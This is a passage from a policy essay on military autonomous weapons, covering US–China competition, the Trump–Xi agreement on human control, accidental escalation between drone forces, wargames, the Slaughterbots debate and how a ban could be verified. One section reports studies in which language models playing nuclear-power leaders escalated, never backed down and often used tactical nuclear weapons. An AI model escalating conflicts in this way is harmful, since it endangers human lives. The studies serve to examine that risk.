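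Resolving the accountability dispute would require different records. For each wrongful strike, the Pentagon could publish whether investigators identified a cause, whom it disciplined and whether it paid the families. If investigators found a responsible person about as often after autonomous strikes as after ordinary ones, the accountability gap would mostly be a general failure of military justice. There would be a strong case for restricting an autonomous weapon if investigators kept blaming its wrongful strikes on software errors that no one could have foreseen.

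## Disputed point: whether US restraint would slow the spread of these weapons

Even if trials showed that an autonomous weapon killed more civilians than a piloted one, many Americans would still want the military to have it in case China or Russia got it first. People who favor limits think American restraint could slow the spread of such weapons. Debates on this point usually fail to separate four claims: that rivals will build the weapons anyway, that an arms race makes accidental war more likely, that cheap autonomous weapons will reach terrorists and repressive rulers, and that nobody could verify compliance with a ban.

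Any of these claims can be true without the others. For instance, if rivals will build the weapons anyway and an arms race is dangerous, rules on how everyone uses the weapons may do more good than giving the weapons up.

### Would Russia and China build them anyway?

Russia would almost certainly keep developing autonomous weapons even if the United States held back, because Ukraine jams its drones and a drone that needs no radio link is less vulnerable to jamming. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in a year and needed many more, according to the newsletter article *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Most of Russia's small attack drones have pilots, but Ukrainian investigators concluded that no pilot controlled the one that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia gas station in July 2026. In Geneva that November, Russia cited its earlier paper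 arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests, Jurist reports.

China's plans are harder to read. It showed AI-powered drones at a military parade in September 2025, but nobody can tell from a parade how much the software decides. Some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*

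In 2018 China said at the Geneva talks that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn new abilities on their own beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban while giving up very little.

Whether US restraint could influence a rival depends on why the rival wants the weapon. American planners want drones that can search for warships after losing contact with their operators, and they would want them even if China had none. Chinese planners presumably want drones that can find American aircraft carriers for the same kind of reason, so a country that holds back alone gains nothing. But two countries might each prefer that nobody had small drones that hunt soldiers, and build them only for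 fear that the other will. A limit could then hold if each side could verify the other's compliance. The argument that rivals will build these weapons anyway is therefore more convincing for anti-ship drones than for drones that target people.

American programs probably affect Chinese ones to some extent. Bajak reported in 2023 that Replicator, the Pentagon's mass drone program, was meant to keep pace with China. A Chinese general could likewise point to Replicator when asking for money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this competition to the nuclear arms race and warns that only those willing to compromise on safety stay in it. The comparison seems overstated for a program that fielded hundreds of drones, many of them directed by people.

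### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

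Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human. If the agreement covers only major operations, it would allow almost every weapon in this debate. For example, a commander's decision to send out the Sandpiper, the imaginary Navy drone that searches for enemy boats by itself, would satisfy it. The agreement also wouldn't cover the small accidents that most people expect to start an unintended war.

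The agreement has a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had laid the groundwork, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*.

In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Their militaries plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). These practical steps may matter more than the principle Bessent announced, because a government whose drone has sunk a ship by mistake needs a quick and believable way to say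 so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could put the Shenzhen agreement in writing then.

### How two automated forces could start a fight

A battle between two countries' drones is usually compared to automated stock trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one key contract for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to pause a drone battle.

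If American and Chinese drone boats in the same strait were all programmed to fire back when attacked, one boat's software could start an exchange of fire by mistaking a sharp turn for an attack and firing a single shot. If each side answered every shot with an average of one and a half shots, and each answer took three seconds, the tenth answer would come half a minute after the mistake and consist of about 58 shots. An officer who needed a minute to work out what was happening would be too late to prevent this escalation.

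Now suppose the American boats fire only one shot for every two they receive, while the Chinese boats behave as before. Each time both sides return fire, the shooting falls to 0.75 of its previous level (0.5 times 1.5), so the exchange dies out. Real forces are much more complicated and can run out of ammunition. But the example shows why one country's restraint could prevent an accidental war even if its rival never changed its software. The drawback is that the American boats would also respond more weakly to deliberate attacks.

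Experts reached a similar conclusion in a tabletop exercise that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran on encounters with Chinese drones and crewless vessels. They thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them or accepted and then broke them, Breaking Defense reported in 2024. Existing agreements fit these machines badly. Some require round-the-clock lookouts, which a crewless vessel can't have, and others cover only craft with people aboard, according to Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the exercise.

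Uncrewed weapons can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people seemed disproportionate when the aircraft had no crew. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that autonomous systems could sometimes buy leaders time. But uncrewed weapons can also make it easier to start a war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that an aggressive government would face less scrutiny at home if it could attack without risking its own soldiers.

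The worst case involves nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alert to be a malfunction. An officer who trusted the software more might have passed the warning on.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. If so, a US drone fleet that could find Chinese missile submarines might push China toward faster, more automated nuclear forces, even if the United States kept AI entirely out of its own.

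There have been no real nuclear attacks on this scale for software to learn from. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives this as one reason governments will not let machines make nuclear decisions. Horowitz argues that the same lack of data makes an AI warning system more likely to fail if a government does install one. Both points seem right, and the danger is mostly in warning systems, since governments have been much more willing to promise human control over launches than over warning systems.

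### What the wargames found

The best-known exercise appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the think tank RAND. Players managed a conventional conflict between forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to allow. Some changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

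A government that switches its weapons to automatic makes its threat more believable by giving up some of its ability to hold back, but this also leaves it less chance to correct a mistake. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

RAND called its study exploratory. A single game can show that a route to war is plausible, but not how likely it is. The players also knew that nobody would die, so they may have taken risks that real leaders would avoid.

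Joshua Keating (2026), a Vox correspondent, describes a newer game in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. In fall 2025 he joined a Hoover Institution exercise in which staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. His group thought it was being cautious, but its AI-enabled system then malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing soldiers. The two countries came to the brink of war. The organizers had scripted the malfunction, so the game is evidence about how people react to such an accident but not about how often one would happen.

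In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way or withdrew, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Time pressure also changed the results, with GPT-5.2 winning none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one.

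League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's simulations. Their own small exercise, a border dispute between two nuclear powers, went differently. The AI players kept avoiding war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

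League and Dawson suspect that the goals the game's designers set cause much of the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move, while Payne's had to choose from a fixed list, so the difference in either goals or available moves might explain the results.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

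These experiments are a good reason to be careful about asking a chatbot for advice in a crisis, but they are weak evidence about drones, whose software mostly labels pictures and doesn't weigh threats or bluff. Nobody seems to have published a large experiment in which two realistic automated forces, following the rules of engagement that armies would use, meet thousands of times. That would be the most direct test of the fear that an arms race leads to accidental war.

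### *Slaughterbots*

The argument about terrorists and repressive rulers draws heavily on *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film that the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, released in November 2017. In the film, a company sells palm-sized drones that recognize and kill people. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists.

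Russell argues that autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction. Killing thousands of people with rifles or piloted drones takes many willing fighters, but autonomous drones need no pilots, so a buyer could launch as many as they could afford. The drones could also pick victims by face or uniform. They would be especially useful to a dictator, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

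Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, called the film *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that the film assumes governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defense exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought something as simple as chicken wire could stop such drones. He also argued that a ban would not prevent terrorists from building their own crude versions.

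Russell and three co-authors replied that an arms race would shift power from governments, which are partly restrained by treaties and trade, to unrestrained groups. They called Scharre's claim that a ban would fail "inconsistent with the historical record", according to the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). In a last response, Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically possible and disagreed mainly about how people and institutions would react, according to CNAS (2018).

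Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Governments do now mass-produce small lethal drones, but most need a pilot and are meant for use against armies. Some pilots have hunted civilians. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on people in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity. So small drones can terrorize a city without autonomy, but each attack still requires a pilot, a limit that Russell expects to disappear.

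Scharre was largely right about defenses. According to Center for AI Safety researcher Choussat (2026), nets now hang over miles of Ukrainian roads, and many attack drones never reach their targets. But the most important of these defenses is jamming, which doesn't work against drones that need no signal.

Scharre's confidence that governments can keep military weapons away from armed groups looks less justified because Iran has supplied the Houthis in Yemen with attack drones. Armed groups have also launched several drones at once. In 2018, Scharre himself cited an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and predicted more like it. Still, no armed group is publicly known to have carried out anything like the massacres in the film.

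Choussat makes the newest version of Russell's case, arguing that drones might be ready for massacres before they are ready for most military work. Armies still use pilots largely because software struggles to tell enemies from friends and civilians on a battlefield, but an attacker who wants to kill civilians doesn't need to make that distinction. Choussat adds that defenses can protect a base much better than a whole city.

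This is a serious argument, but it assumes that a group could combine abilities engineers have mostly demonstrated separately and make them work reliably in thousands of machines. The Pentagon, with a billion dollars, struggled to get the software to do this. A group that didn't care whom it killed would need less coordination, but it would also have far less money and far fewer engineers. A hostile government seems a more realistic threat than a terrorist cell, and Choussat also thinks such drones would appeal most to rogue states that want to deter stronger countries. Zachary Kallenborn, who classes armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, however, expects them to be poor deterrents.

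How much American restraint would help depends on where attackers get their drones. Restraint could do little about homemade ones. Scharre said he had found the free software tools online in about three minutes, according to Michigan Public (2018). Restraint could matter more for factory-made weapons, which are usually deadlier. A Japanese cult that made its own sarin killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, while Iraq's army killed thousands with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988. If no country produced small autonomous drones for killing people, terrorists could not steal or buy good ones. But that would require China, Russia, Iran and Turkey to hold back as well.

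Defenses against these weapons would help whether Russell or Scharre is right. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, wants governments to fund research on defenses now and warns that cities and police cars can't use systems that the military keeps secret.

### Could anyone check a ban?

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but photographs can't show them whether a drone is piloted or autonomous, because both kinds may have the same camera, motors and computer. A piloted drone that can follow a truck its pilot has marked already has most of the software it needs to be autonomous. A programmer might only have to let it act on its own identification of targets without waiting for approval. An army could show inspectors the piloted version and load the autonomous software later the same day.

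Reading a weapon's code would help inspectors, but no army wants to reveal it, because an enemy who knew how a classifier worked could learn to fool it. Most proposed treaties would also allow many autonomous weapons, so inspectors would have to work out how commanders intended to use the software they found.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of attacks instead of inspecting drones. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of what its operator saw and when the operator approved the attack. The army would publish a short code computed from that record, and the code would no longer match if anyone later changed the record. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for its record without seeing any others. An army could still fake an approval at the time or leave some drones out of the system, but it would have to plan the deception in advance.

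Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in a 2022 CNAS report on arms control for AI, considered limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical characteristics. After the Zaporizhzhia attack, the lack of antennas helped investigators recognize the drones as autonomous. A treaty could therefore require every small attack drone to carry a working radio link, and wreckage would sometimes expose a violation. An antenna would not prove compliance, though, since a drone that has one can still choose its own targets. The treaty would also ban the drones that the military most wants for jammed conditions.

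Rules on use are the easiest to check, because the other side is often there to watch. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in which countries would share information about deploying systems that use machine learning. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their navies wouldn't harass each other's ships. Neither navy needed inspectors to know when a ship came too close. Such an agreement wouldn't stop anyone from building autonomous weapons, but it could make the strait in the earlier example less dangerous.

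### Blinding lasers, landmines and chemical weapons

The ban on blinding lasers has held best, even without inspections. In 1995 members of the convention that hosts the Geneva talks banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States canceled a laser weapon program that year, and China later reportedly stopped making a portable blinding laser. The ban was narrow and came before armies depended on these weapons. Armies gave up very little because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

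Landmines are cheap and useful to a country that fears invasion, which made banning them harder. Even so, more than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning them, and they destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and several of its neighbors moved to leave the treaty in 2025. The ban began to fail among countries that expected to need mines, though it worked well elsewhere.

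Chemical weapons have the strongest system of checks. A 1925 agreement banned their use but allowed countries to keep stocks, and Iraq broke it repeatedly in the 1980s. The 1993 convention added inspectors and required members to destroy their stocks. By July 2023 they had destroyed everything they had declared. Modern armies had also found gas unreliable against troops with masks. Syria still used sarin in 2013, and after giving up its declared stocks it attacked towns with chlorine, an industrial chemical too common for a treaty to eliminate. Drones pose the same problem because their parts come from civilian factories.

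A ban's success seems to depend less on verification than on whether armies think they need the weapon. A general ban on autonomous weapons would probably do badly, because the United States and China both have strong reasons to want drones that can find ships. A ban on weapons that target people has a better chance, but not for much longer. Ukraine has reportedly tested drones that target people, and if they prove useful in trenches, the ban will resemble the one on mines.

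### What would change each side's mind

The United States could test the claim that rivals will build these weapons whatever it does. It could announce that for two years it would not field autonomous weapons that target people, and invite China to do the same. It would give up little military capability, because it has no publicly known weapon of this kind in service. If China went on buying and exporting them, believers in restraint should admit that restraint had failed with China. If China matched the pause, people who make the claim about rivals would have to explain China's decision.

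Militaries could study the risk of accidental war by simulating thousands of encounters between automated forces, varying how fast and how strongly each side responds. If modest limits on firing back nearly always stopped the fighting, the danger would be mostly a design problem that supporters of rapid fielding could solve without a treaty. If the fighting still spread, they would have a good reason to slow down.

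Scharre's view of terrorism would be much harder to defend if investigators began finding that armed groups had factory-made autonomous drones. Russell's would look weaker if these groups were still using a few homemade drones at a time after another decade of mass production.

A trial could also show how much inspectors can detect. Two allied countries could give inspectors 100 drones, half of them secretly altered to attack without human approval, and allow only the access that China might accept. If the inspectors sorted 90 correctly, opponents could no longer call a ban impossible to check. If they sorted about 50 correctly, no better than guessing, treaty supporters should stop promising inspections and concentrate on rules on how the weapons are used.
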